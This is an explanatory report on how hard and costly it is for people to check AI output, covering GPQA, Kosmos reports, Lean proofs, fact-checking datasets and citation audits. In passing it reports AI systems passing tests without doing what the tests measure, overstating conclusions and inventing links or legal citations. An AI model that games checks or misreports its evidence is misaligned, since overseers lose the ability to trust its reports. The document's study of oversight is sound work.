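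*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises results in which skilled people from outside the subject answered 34% of the questions correctly, though they spent over 30 minutes on each on average and had unrestricted web access. Specialists who held or were working towards a PhD in the subject answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards.

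Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If the outsiders either worked out the answer or guessed at random, the share they worked out, k, follows from

k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 = 0.34

which gives k = 12%. On this simple assumption, half an hour of searching settled about one question in eight, and outsiders spent more than four hours for each answer that they owed to knowledge rather than luck. The same calculation gives 53% for the specialists.

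GPQA was designed to contain questions that outsiders cannot answer, so its result is weak evidence about typical scientific claims, many of which an outsider can confirm from an abstract. Choosing between four answers also differs from checking one, since a checker can search for the proposed answer directly. GPQA is useful for oversight as a warning that a non-specialist searching without AI help cannot check some claims, however long the search.

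AI systems have since overtaken the people in the study. Researchers usually test AI systems on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and much stronger models have appeared since. These scores can't be compared directly with the specialists' 65%, because that figure covers the whole test, but AI systems now routinely answer questions that a capable outsider could not check in half an hour.

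### Data, literature and interpretation

Reports on new research are also hard to check because some of their claims have never been published. Kosmos is an AI system that takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on its findings. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), many of whom work for the company that built the system, asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists could read the report for context but could not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

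| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Implied number | What the scientist did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | Analysed the same data independently |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | Searched for support in published papers |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | Judged whether a conclusion followed from the findings |

Overall, the scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Kosmos was least reliable in its synthesis statements, which interpret its results. There were only 19 of these, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the scientists also noticed that Kosmos tended to overstate its claims.

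Examples show how the three kinds of check differ. Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. A scientist who repeated the analysis found no significant correlation and concluded that the system had mixed up the values for some of the animals. To test a claim that carnosine has a specialised role at the cell membrane, a scientist needed to know that it dissolves in water and mainly works elsewhere. Kosmos also interpreted a small rise in the share of one type of fat in cooled brains, from about 30% to 31%, as a protective adaptation. The scientist accepted the numbers but doubted that they supported this interpretation, because untreated mice fell between the two groups.

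The last check needed no new analysis, because the instructions told scientists to assume that the findings behind a synthesis statement were correct. This makes synthesis look more reliable than it would be in practice. Suppose a conclusion rests on two data-analysis findings, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that both findings and the inference are sound is

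0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579 = 42%

The ratings may also be somewhat generous because the scientists had help that a reader of the original report would not have had. They could at first answer "unsure", but where a statement was unclear, the company clarified it or supplied more information and then asked for a definite verdict.

Mitchener and colleagues do not report how long the ratings took. To estimate how much work Kosmos saves, however, they assume that a scientist needs two hours for one data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. An average Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries. Each discovery has 25 claims, which together draw on eight or nine pieces of work by Kosmos's agents. If each piece were a two-hour analysis, repeating them all would take 48 to 72 person-hours, several times as long as a whole Kosmos run. Scientists who only read the code would finish sooner, but they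 might accept a plausible mistake that a fresh analysis would expose.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can do the longest part of checking a proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in full detail. A small program at its core, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the ones before. With Lean, a person can verify a thousand-page proof as quickly as a one-page proof of the same theorem, whereas longer AI output usually takes longer to check.

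People must still confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim made in words, which is easy to get wrong. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, because they include no negative numbers. A formal statement that uses such a subtraction may differ from the ordinary statement it resembles, and the kernel will still accept a correct proof of it. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is an experimental collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. The kernel has accepted all the translations, but Google DeepMind warns that a person still has to check whether each formal statement is faithful to the paper.

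The most prominent recent case concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, together with a Lean version. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote on 3 November that they were checking the Lean definitions and problem statement against the standard ones, and the Lean version against the accompanying text.

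In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Recognising that the first test was insufficient required people who knew what the theory must satisfy.

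The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it rests on, a fault that Lean cannot detect. The review took weeks, though the committee did not publish the number of hours. Even with Lean checking the proofs, the committee's five experts could not keep up with OpenAI's output on this one problem. By late November they had further material from the company that they had not yet assessed, and they released it labeled as unassessed.

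Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP in the same month, and Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" that both come with Lean versions. The permanent is a quantity computed from a table of numbers. The theorem is that no method can compute the permanent of every table using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size. A person who reads the Lean version has to check how it defines a method of computation. If the definition accidentally excluded negative numbers, for instance, Lean's proof checker would still accept the proof, but the theorem would be one that mathematicians have known since the 1980s. A specialist can check a definition like this far more quickly than the proof.

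Readers also need to check that the Lean code is what it appears to be. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of those without any because of a sign error. The post argues that AI-written Lean code is valuable evidence once somebody has run certain tests on it, but that nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's papers. Caution is needed partly because AI systems sometimes pass a test without doing what it was meant to measure. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can also have errors, and its developers had to fix a bug that affected its soundness earlier in the year.

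With these precautions, the division of labour in Lean is better than in the DeepFact audits. An automatic checker can omit relevant evidence about the world, so a specialist may need to search for it. A proof that Lean's kernel has accepted has no such gap between the definitions and the theorem. But Lean can prove only claims that follow from definitions and axioms. It cannot prove what share of the PILLAR trial's participants preferred an injection, because that depends on what they told the researchers.

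## Claims for which evidence is missing, private or disputed

People who check claims about the world often can't decide whether a claim is true, because the decisive evidence may be unpublished, contradictory or still in the future. This differs from checking a proof in Lean, where the kernel has all the information required. Expertise helps less with these claims, since a specialist can't make a ministry reply any sooner. Undecided claims also limit what a spot check can measure. In the Japanese collection, 29% of the claims stayed undecided. Among the claims that could be true or false, the share that were false could therefore be anywhere from about 14%, if all the undecided claims were true, to 46%, if none were, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

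### What 4,568 published fact-checks involved

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had checked. Annotators turned each published check into questions and answers, with a web source for each answer. They also recorded each claim's type and how the fact-checkers had checked it. About 61% of the claims concerned an event or a property of something, 30% a number, 12% a cause, 10% a quotation and 7% somebody's position on an issue, with some claims belonging to more than one type.

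Fact-checkers relied on written evidence for most claims but also consulted an expert for about 30% of them. The share was similar in two batches of claims later added to the collection, at 38% in the first and 30% in the second.

The annotation cost 40,835 euros, or about 9 euros per claim. That is a low price for difficult claims because journalists had already done the hard part. The annotators could read the journalists' fact-check and open the documents it linked to, though they could not cite the fact-check itself as evidence. At the 50 dollars an hour that the Japanese project paid, three hours of original research would cost 150 dollars.

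People often reached different verdicts even when they had a fact-check to follow. One annotator collected the evidence and gave a verdict, and another gave a verdict from that evidence alone. The two differed on about a quarter of the claims, so new annotators repeated the work on those, and the project dropped any claim on which they also disagreed. A separate group later repeated the work on 100 of the remaining claims, and the kappa between the two sets of verdicts was 0.62. With four possible labels and the version of kappa the project used, this means the two sets agreed on about 71% of the claims. If each claim has one right verdict, the average error rate of the two sets was at least 14%.

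The collection still makes real-world claims look easier to check than they are. Only 6 to 9% of its claims are labeled "not enough evidence", because fact-checkers tend to publish the checks they can finish. The collection also sorts claims by what they are about, which is a poor guide to how hard they are to check. A claim about an event may take one minute to check or be impossible to settle, depending on what evidence exists.

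### Claims that something never happened

One good source can establish that something happened. To establish that it never did, a checker has to search everywhere the evidence might be, and an empty search only makes the claim more likely. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the thing did happen, and d the chance that the search would have found it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that it happened anyway is

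p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

The chance that a search finds existing evidence depends heavily on the query. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims from their collection and found that Google returned the necessary evidence for 16 when the queries were questions written by annotators. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, used the text of the same claims as queries and found complete evidence for only six. Suppose there is a 20% chance that evidence for a claim exists. At these rates, an empty search lowers that chance to about 5% if the queries were good questions, but only to about 15% if they repeated the claim.

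An official register makes the check much easier if it is complete, but the Brazilian fact-checkers Aos Fatos told Full Fact that "you cannot blindly believe an official database." In January 2020 they investigated whether an actress whom President Bolsonaro had chosen as culture secretary was receiving a pension as the daughter of a military official. They searched a ministry database that was supposed to name every recipient and did not find her. The database turned out to be incomplete, and they had to withdraw their article and apologise.

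Words such as "first", "only" and "no study has" turn an ordinary claim into one for which evidence is missing, private or disputed. An example is Liz Truss's claim to be the first prime minister from a comprehensive school.

### Figures that only a government or a company holds

Many countries have transparency laws that let people request unpublished official figures. Fact-checkers in Turkey, Spain and Colombia told Full Fact that they had used such laws, sometimes successfully, but that doing so always delayed important checks by months. The Turkish organisation, Teyit, often gets a refusal on the grounds that answering would require further research. In the Philippines, Rappler waited months for a list of the projects in a government building programme, and still had no start and end dates for them when interviewed.

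Fact-checkers' requests for information mostly involve waiting, but they also take work. Rappler and the Nigerian organisation Dubawa have both received PDF files of thousands of pages and had to extract the data from them. Full Fact's staff once went through thirteen government press offices with a question about a bath product. Nobody has published how many person-hours such requests take.

How long a check takes also depends on the country. Greek fact-checkers, used to slow and evasive replies, were amazed that Germany's interior ministry had answered their German colleagues within hours. Tanzania's government banned fact-checkers from collecting their own data. PesaCheck, which works there, moved from checking claims about public finance to claims about health and education, where the government was more willing to share figures.

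Even an official figure may not settle a claim. Dubawa uses Nigeria's population figures but doubts them, because the last census was in 2006 and people disputed its results.

Evidence held by companies can be even harder to get, since transparency laws generally cover only public bodies. For example, OpenAI presumably knows how often ChatGPT's users open a cited source, but outsiders have had to rely on what users say in surveys. If an AI answer gives a figure for this without a source, a checker can establish that no such figure is public, but not whether the figure is right. A request to the company is worth sending only if the claim matters enough that somebody would act on a reply months later. For an estimate of last month's error rate, it is more sensible to record "not enough evidence" and move on.

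### Causes

Suppose an AI answer says that a higher minimum wage cost a city 5,000 jobs. The checker can look up employment before and after the increase, but the claim is about the difference between two quantities:

effect = what happened − what would have happened otherwise

Nobody can observe what would have happened in the city if the wage had not changed. Researchers estimate it by running a randomised trial or by comparing the city with similar places that kept the same wage, and they may disagree about which places are similar. A checker who can't do that research has to find the existing studies, judge how good their comparisons are and see whether they agree. If nobody has studied the city, even a specialist may be unable to judge the claim.

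It also helps to know why somebody believes a causal claim. Schlichtkrull and colleagues take an example from earlier research, the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. Searching for evidence that vaccines harm sharks is unlikely to turn up anything relevant, but a checker can investigate the reasoning behind the claim, which was that manufacturers need a chemical extracted from sharks. An AI answer may give its reasoning a sentence or two away from the claim, so people who check causal claims should see the whole answer.

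There is little evidence on how much longer causal claims take to check or how often people get them wrong. Akhtar and colleagues call causal claims typically more challenging than numerical ones, but the AI systems they tested did better on causal claims. The best system gave the right verdict with adequate evidence for 41% of causal claims and 17% of numerical ones. This may be partly because fact-checkers choose causal claims that somebody has already studied or that are plainly baseless.

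### Statistics and facts that change

Public statistics can also take a lot of work to check, because someone has to decide which ones to compare. For *TSVer* (2025), Strong and Vlachos collected 304 claims from fact-checking sites and matched them with 400 sets of annual figures on subjects such as emissions, health and tax. They left out claims that a look-up or simple arithmetic would settle. The sets averaged about 11,000 records each.

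In 2021, Boris Johnson made a claim about Britain's emissions and economic growth since 1990. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supported the claim using figures up to 2019. The annotators and the original fact-checkers also counted 2020, when the pandemic had an extraordinary effect on the figures, and concluded that Johnson had relied on outdated data. Both calculations can be correct. Politicians often choose the years that suit them, and the dispute here is over which years give a fair picture.

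The annotators' kappa was 0.77, which with four labels means they agreed on about 83% of verdicts. But they judged figures and periods that other people had already selected, so the kappa leaves out most of the disagreement about which years to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 had to choose the figures themselves, and were correct on about 64% and 63% of claims. Calling every claim false would have scored about 54%. Both models are now well behind the best ones, and nobody has reported how long people need to check these claims.

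Repeating the calculation with a few different start and end years takes little work and shows whether the verdict depends on the choice of years. If it does, the checker can report that instead of defending one period.

Other verdicts change because new evidence arrives. On 9 April 2021 the American fact-checking site Snopes examined a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and rated it "Unproven". Three days later another American site, PolitiFact, rated it "False". Each verdict may have been reasonable when it was published.

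If an AI system gives an answer in March and someone checks it in June, the checker needs to know what was true in March and what evidence existed then. Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited their annotators' searches to pages published before each claim, but Google's publication dates are estimates and some later pages got through. Saving the relevant pages on the day the AI system answers would avoid much of the work of reconstructing the evidence, but it would not help where statistics lag behind. Africa Check told Full Fact that it cannot fully refute some claims about South Africa because the official data are not up to date.

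### Wording that people read differently

Snopes and PolitiFact have checked many of the same rumours, which makes it possible to see how often two professional organisations disagree. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, used software to match 749 of Snopes's claims with similar ones from PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 and different ratings to 228. The researchers read through the 228 and sorted them by cause:

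| Why the ratings differed | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 | Snopes has extra labels, such as "Satire" |
| Different focus | 59 | Whether Congress gave itself a 21% pay rise |
| Not quite the same claim | 57 | Five people died in the Capitol riot, or only one died that day |
| Different timing | 13 | DMX's vaccination |
| Contradiction | 1 | What Ben Carson meant by "anyone" |

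On the pay rise, Snopes and PolitiFact agreed that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budget for lawmakers' offices had gone up. In the last case, Carson had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship, and the sites checked a claim that he had said this of illegal immigrants. Snopes thought he meant immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True". PolitiFact pointed out that "anyone" could include any American and rated it "Mostly False".

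Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree very well, with one real conflict in 749 pairs of claims. That is fair for clear falsehoods, but it treats 59 differences of focus as minor, and many of those are disagreements about what a claim means. If all 59 count as disagreements and the 57 mismatched pairs are excluded, the sites disagreed on 60 of 692 claims, or 9%. The sites do not always work independently, since PolitiFact cited Snopes's article when it checked a claim about DMX. An earlier comparison of PolitiFact with the Washington Post's fact-checkers, which Lee and colleagues cite, found good agreement on obvious truths and falsehoods but less on statements in between.

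When checkers disagree because they read a claim differently, more searching rarely resolves the disagreement. Writing down how they read the claim before they look for evidence takes less effort. If two checkers find that they read "pay" differently, they can record a verdict for each meaning, and neither verdict has to count as an error.

### Conflicting evidence and automatic checkers

AVeriTeC has a separate label for claims that sources disagree on or that mislead by omission. One example is an American congressman's statement in 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions. Total emissions had fallen from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but an estimate for 2018 showed carbon dioxide emissions rising by 3.4%.

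The first automatic checkers could hardly recognise claims with conflicting evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave their checker the evidence that annotators had collected, so it didn't have to search for any. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases a system finds with how often its reports are correct, was 0.74 for refuted claims and 0.15 for conflicting ones. About nine in ten of the claims it labelled as conflicting belonged in other categories, often because it treated background information as evidence against the claim.

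Two competitions on new claims followed. A system earned credit only if its verdict was right and its evidence adequate. The table gives the results of the winning systems:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models allowed | Any | Open models on one graphics processor, with a minute per claim |
| All claims | 63% | 33% |
| Supported claims | 64% | 18% |
| Refuted claims | 73% | 40% |
| Not enough evidence | 12% | 10% |
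| Conflicting evidence | 19% | 6% |

The fall from 63% to 33% doesn't mean that automatic checking got worse, because in 2025 the organisers limited computing power and used a stricter and better test of the evidence. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the earlier test, based on matching words, had almost no relation to human judgements of the evidence. Some of the documents supplied for that round were also fact-checks of the claims the systems had to judge, which may have made the task too easy. In a 2026 competition on claims that combine an image with text, the winner scored 55%, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

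The poor results in the last two rows are partly an artifact of the mix of claims. About two-thirds of the claims were false, so a system could raise its score more by improving on false claims than by learning to recognise the rare labels. One 2024 team stopped its system from ever using the rare labels and still finished fifth of 21.

When people read the evidence the systems had retrieved and judged it insufficient, the systems had still called the claim supported or refuted about 72% of the time in 2024 and 70% in 2025. The samples were small, but this is the more worrying result for oversight, because a definite verdict gives a person no reason to look again.

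Automatic checkers can also report that evidence is missing when they have already retrieved it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 293 claims, using small collections of passages in which the evidence was easy to find. The checker wrongly reported a lack of evidence for 34 claims, and for 33 of these it had retrieved everything it needed. In 15 of those 33 cases the model declined to give a verdict, and in the other 18 it gave one that the software's validation rules overturned. Larger models may do better, but when an automatic checker sets claims aside as unverifiable, people should recheck a sample of them.

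### Forecasts

Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded forecasts and opinions because nobody could verify them. AI answers contain many forecasts, for example that a country's population will fall below a certain level by 2040. The outcome will eventually show whether the forecast was right, but too late for anyone who has to decide today whether the system is reliable.

An AI system that names the source of its forecasts gives people something they can easily check. For example, they can check whether the national statistics office has published a projection, though a published projection can still turn out to be wrong.

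Checking probabilistic forecasts takes time and many outcomes. If a system gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been a good one. Suppose the system makes 100 such forecasts on unrelated matters and its probabilities are exactly right. Usually between 61 and 79 of them will come true, so even 100 outcomes are barely enough to reveal an error of ten percentage points. Until the outcomes are known, forecasts belong in a separate count, because treating them as true or false would distort the error rate.

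### Findings that need a new experiment

A checker can quickly confirm that a paper reports a laboratory result, but finding out whether the result is right may require repeating the experiment. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Over eight years, it completed 50 experiments from 23 of the papers, at a total cost of about $2 million. That is roughly $40,000 per completed experiment, about 3,000 times what the DeepFact specialists earned per claim. The average includes the cost of work on the 143 experiments that the project never finished.

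Much of the difficulty came before the laboratory work. The papers described none of the 193 experiments fully enough for the team to repeat them without more information, and for about a third of the experiments the original researchers gave no help or did not reply. The results justified some suspicion, because where the original paper reported a positive effect, the effect in the repeat was typically 85% smaller. However, a failed repeat doesn't prove the first result wrong, since small differences in cells or materials can matter. Even spending 40,000 dollars may therefore not settle whether a claim is true.

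A reviewer doing a spot check cannot afford to repeat a study, but can look for a published replication. If there isn't one, the reviewer should record only that the paper reports the result. An AI answer that presents a single unreplicated finding as established fact makes a claim that the evidence does not support.

### Claim types by the cost of checking

No study has compared checking methods across all these types, so the third column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

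| Type of claim | What a check needs | Cheapest reliable check | Measured time or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple look-up | One page that states the fact | A rater, with pages that a program has found | 3 minutes per verdict, or about 12 per claim when people search by hand; share of false claims approved not measured |
| Specialist claim | Several papers and knowledge of the field | A specialist who judges an automatic checker's evidence | 17 minutes and 39% wrong unaided; about 25 minutes in all and 9% wrong after three audits |
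| Something never happened | A search that would have found it | A register known to be complete | Time and error not measured; searching for a claim's own words found complete evidence for 6 of 20 claims |
| Figure held by a government or company | Release of the figure | A request to the holder, or a verdict of "not enough evidence" | Delay of hours to months; working time and error not measured |
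| Cause | Evidence of what would have happened otherwise | A specialist's reading of studies with a comparison group | Human time and error not measured; best AI system scored 41% in 2025 |
| Statistic that depends on the dates chosen | The right figures, places and years | The same calculation with several start and end years | Time not measured; people given the same figures agreed on 83%; best AI model tested was 64% accurate |
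| Fact that changes | Evidence from the date of the answer | A page saved on that date | Time not measured; timing explained 13 differences in 749 pairs of ratings |
| Vague or disputed wording | An agreed meaning | A written interpretation before the search, and a verdict for each meaning | Time not measured; two fact-checking sites differed over focus or meaning on 9% of claims |
| Forecast | The outcome | Waiting, or checking only who made the forecast | Time and error not measured |
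| Finding that needs a new experiment | A repeat of the experiment | A published replication, if there is one | About 40,000 dollars per experiment; error not measured |

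## Checking a claim against its cited source

Much of the work of checking a claim is finding a page that settles it. Many AI systems now supply one by attaching a link or a quotation to what they write. How much this helps depends on what the checker wants to know. Checking whether the source exists takes little effort, checking whether it supports the claim takes more, and checking whether it is right takes the most.

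Suppose an AI answer says that American courts must defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and cites *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. A checker can confirm in seconds, with a free online lookup, that the case exists, and can confirm in a few minutes of reading that the opinion supports the claim. But the claim is false because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, which a checker could not learn from the 1984 opinion. Lawyers use citators, which are databases of how later decisions have treated each case, but the commercial ones require a paid subscription, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Most other fields have nothing like a citator, so a checker has to search for later or better evidence.

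*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also separates whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim, but its last question is whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation. For example, a sound trial in adults may be a bad basis for choosing a child's dose.

### References for human judges

AI developers first added references largely to help the people who judged answers during training. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. The model could copy extracts from the pages it visited to use as references for its answer. Human labelers compared two answers at a time and did not have to research the claims themselves. They counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

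In 56% of comparisons, labelers preferred the best model's answers to those of people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true. But it sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and in one answer it wrote that people can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which matters because readers hardly ever open them.

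DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gave an exact quotation with each answer. Software forced the quotation to match the source word for word, so nobody had to check its wording. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that all of it was true. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure of, these figures rose to 90% and 80%. The raters do seem to have read the quotations, since they accepted only 3.5% of correct answers that the researchers had paired with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article.

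A cited source can support a claim that is false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and the raters marked this as supported. The format encouraged such answers because a true answer also needed a source to quote, and hardly anyone publishes a statement that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

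### Links that lead nowhere

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten AI systems gave in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no old copy of the page. The systems had invented 3% to 13% of their links by this measure, but the archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

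Google's deep research agent had the highest rate of invented links, at 13%. OpenAI's rate was 3.5%, lower than that of six of the eight ordinary search assistants, so long reports don't necessarily have a higher rate of invented links. The ten systems date from 2025 or earlier.

Software can do nearly all the work of checking that a cited page exists, so people need to look at very few links for this purpose. When Rao and colleagues let three newer models use a link checker while preparing an answer, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The checker could not classify between 10% and 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser and found that 89% worked or led to a real page behind a block.

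A working link can still lead to the wrong version of a page. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that the search engines invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles. A copy may lack a correction that the publisher later made to the original.

### How often the source supports the claim

In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people judge answers from four AI search engines. Citations fully supported about half of the sentences, and about three-quarters of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. An audit needs both figures, because a system could avoid bad citations by giving very few.

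Later audits mostly use an AI judge. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions and write reports with citations. Software opened each link, and the judge decided whether the page was on the claim's subject and whether it supported the claim's facts. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported the facts only 39 to 77% of the time. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but only 48% led to pages that supported the facts.

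The method may explain part of the shortfall. If a passage ended with a citation, the software applied that citation to all the uncited sentences before it, which the model may not have intended. The software also judged each source separately, so if a sentence took half its facts from one page and half from another, both citations failed. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the software's judgments by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand, but published no agreement rate. Even so, the gap between relevance and support is too large for a checker to accept a citation after glancing at the page's title.

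When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A report that draws on many searches may therefore need more checking per citation, as well as having more citations to check.

In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. An AI judge scored every pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. The average score is therefore the share of pairs with full support minus the share with none, so the last two columns below can be calculated from the published figures.

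| System | Pairs per report | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 109 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 117 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 78 | 55% | 36% | 9% |

Gemini had the lowest rate of full support but also the fewest citations with no support, while OpenAI's system had the highest rates of both full support and no support. Which of them cites better depends on whether a source that confirms half of a claim is a minor fault or a failure. If an audit reports only "supported" and "unsupported", readers can't tell how the auditors counted partial support.

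To check the judge, three experts scored 120 reports by Qwen's system. On a scale two points wide, the judge's score for a report differed from the experts' average by a mean of 0.29. The researchers had adjusted the judge's instructions to fit these same 120 reports, so it may do worse on others. Errors of this size partly cancel when averaged over 100 reports, but they make a single report's score unreliable.

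Medical answers have similar faults. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and uses a language model to compare them with the answer's sources. The team applied it to seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, yielding 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements were spread at random, 83% of five-statement answers would contain at least one, so they probably cluster in certain answers.

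Doctors also checked SourceCheckup's verdicts. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version of the study, in which doctors reviewed hundreds of statements. The AI judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. A judge no more accurate than a single doctor could produce this result. If each doctor is right 85% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, two doctors will agree about 75% of the time, while an equally accurate judge will agree with a correct consensus 85% of the time.

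One of the errors in that version would be easy to miss. GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. Someone who opened the page would see that it was about defibrillators and might not check further.

A claim can lack a supporting citation and still be true. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source deep research systems, in which some AI agents search and summarise while another assembles the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in the final reports began with the agent that assembled them. About 31% of those were statements that went beyond the information the agent had received. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the agent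 had the information but left out a citation, gave an incomplete set or relied on notes that had none. A person checking such a sentence may have to search for a page the system has already read.

Hirsch and colleagues had two graduate students label each of 50 sentences by hand, with a third settling disagreements. The first two students' labels had a kappa of 0.71, and the automatic method matched the final label for 76% of the sentences. The automatic method is reliable enough to show which kinds of error are common, but not to determine why a particular citation failed.

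### Invented cases in court filings

Court filings show how often people skip even a check that takes seconds. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A barrister's separate count of British cases, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 in October, including suspected cases.

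Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Cost can hardly explain why these lawyers didn't check their citations, because the non-profit Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, lets anyone look up a citation for free. Software developers can also use its service to compare every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million. A successful lookup shows that the case exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a real case may be missing from the collection.

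The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, fewer invented citations are reaching lawyers, and the fall is weak evidence that lawyers have become more careful. The database also can't show what share of lawyers skip the check, because invented cases that lawyers catch before filing don't appear in court records. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

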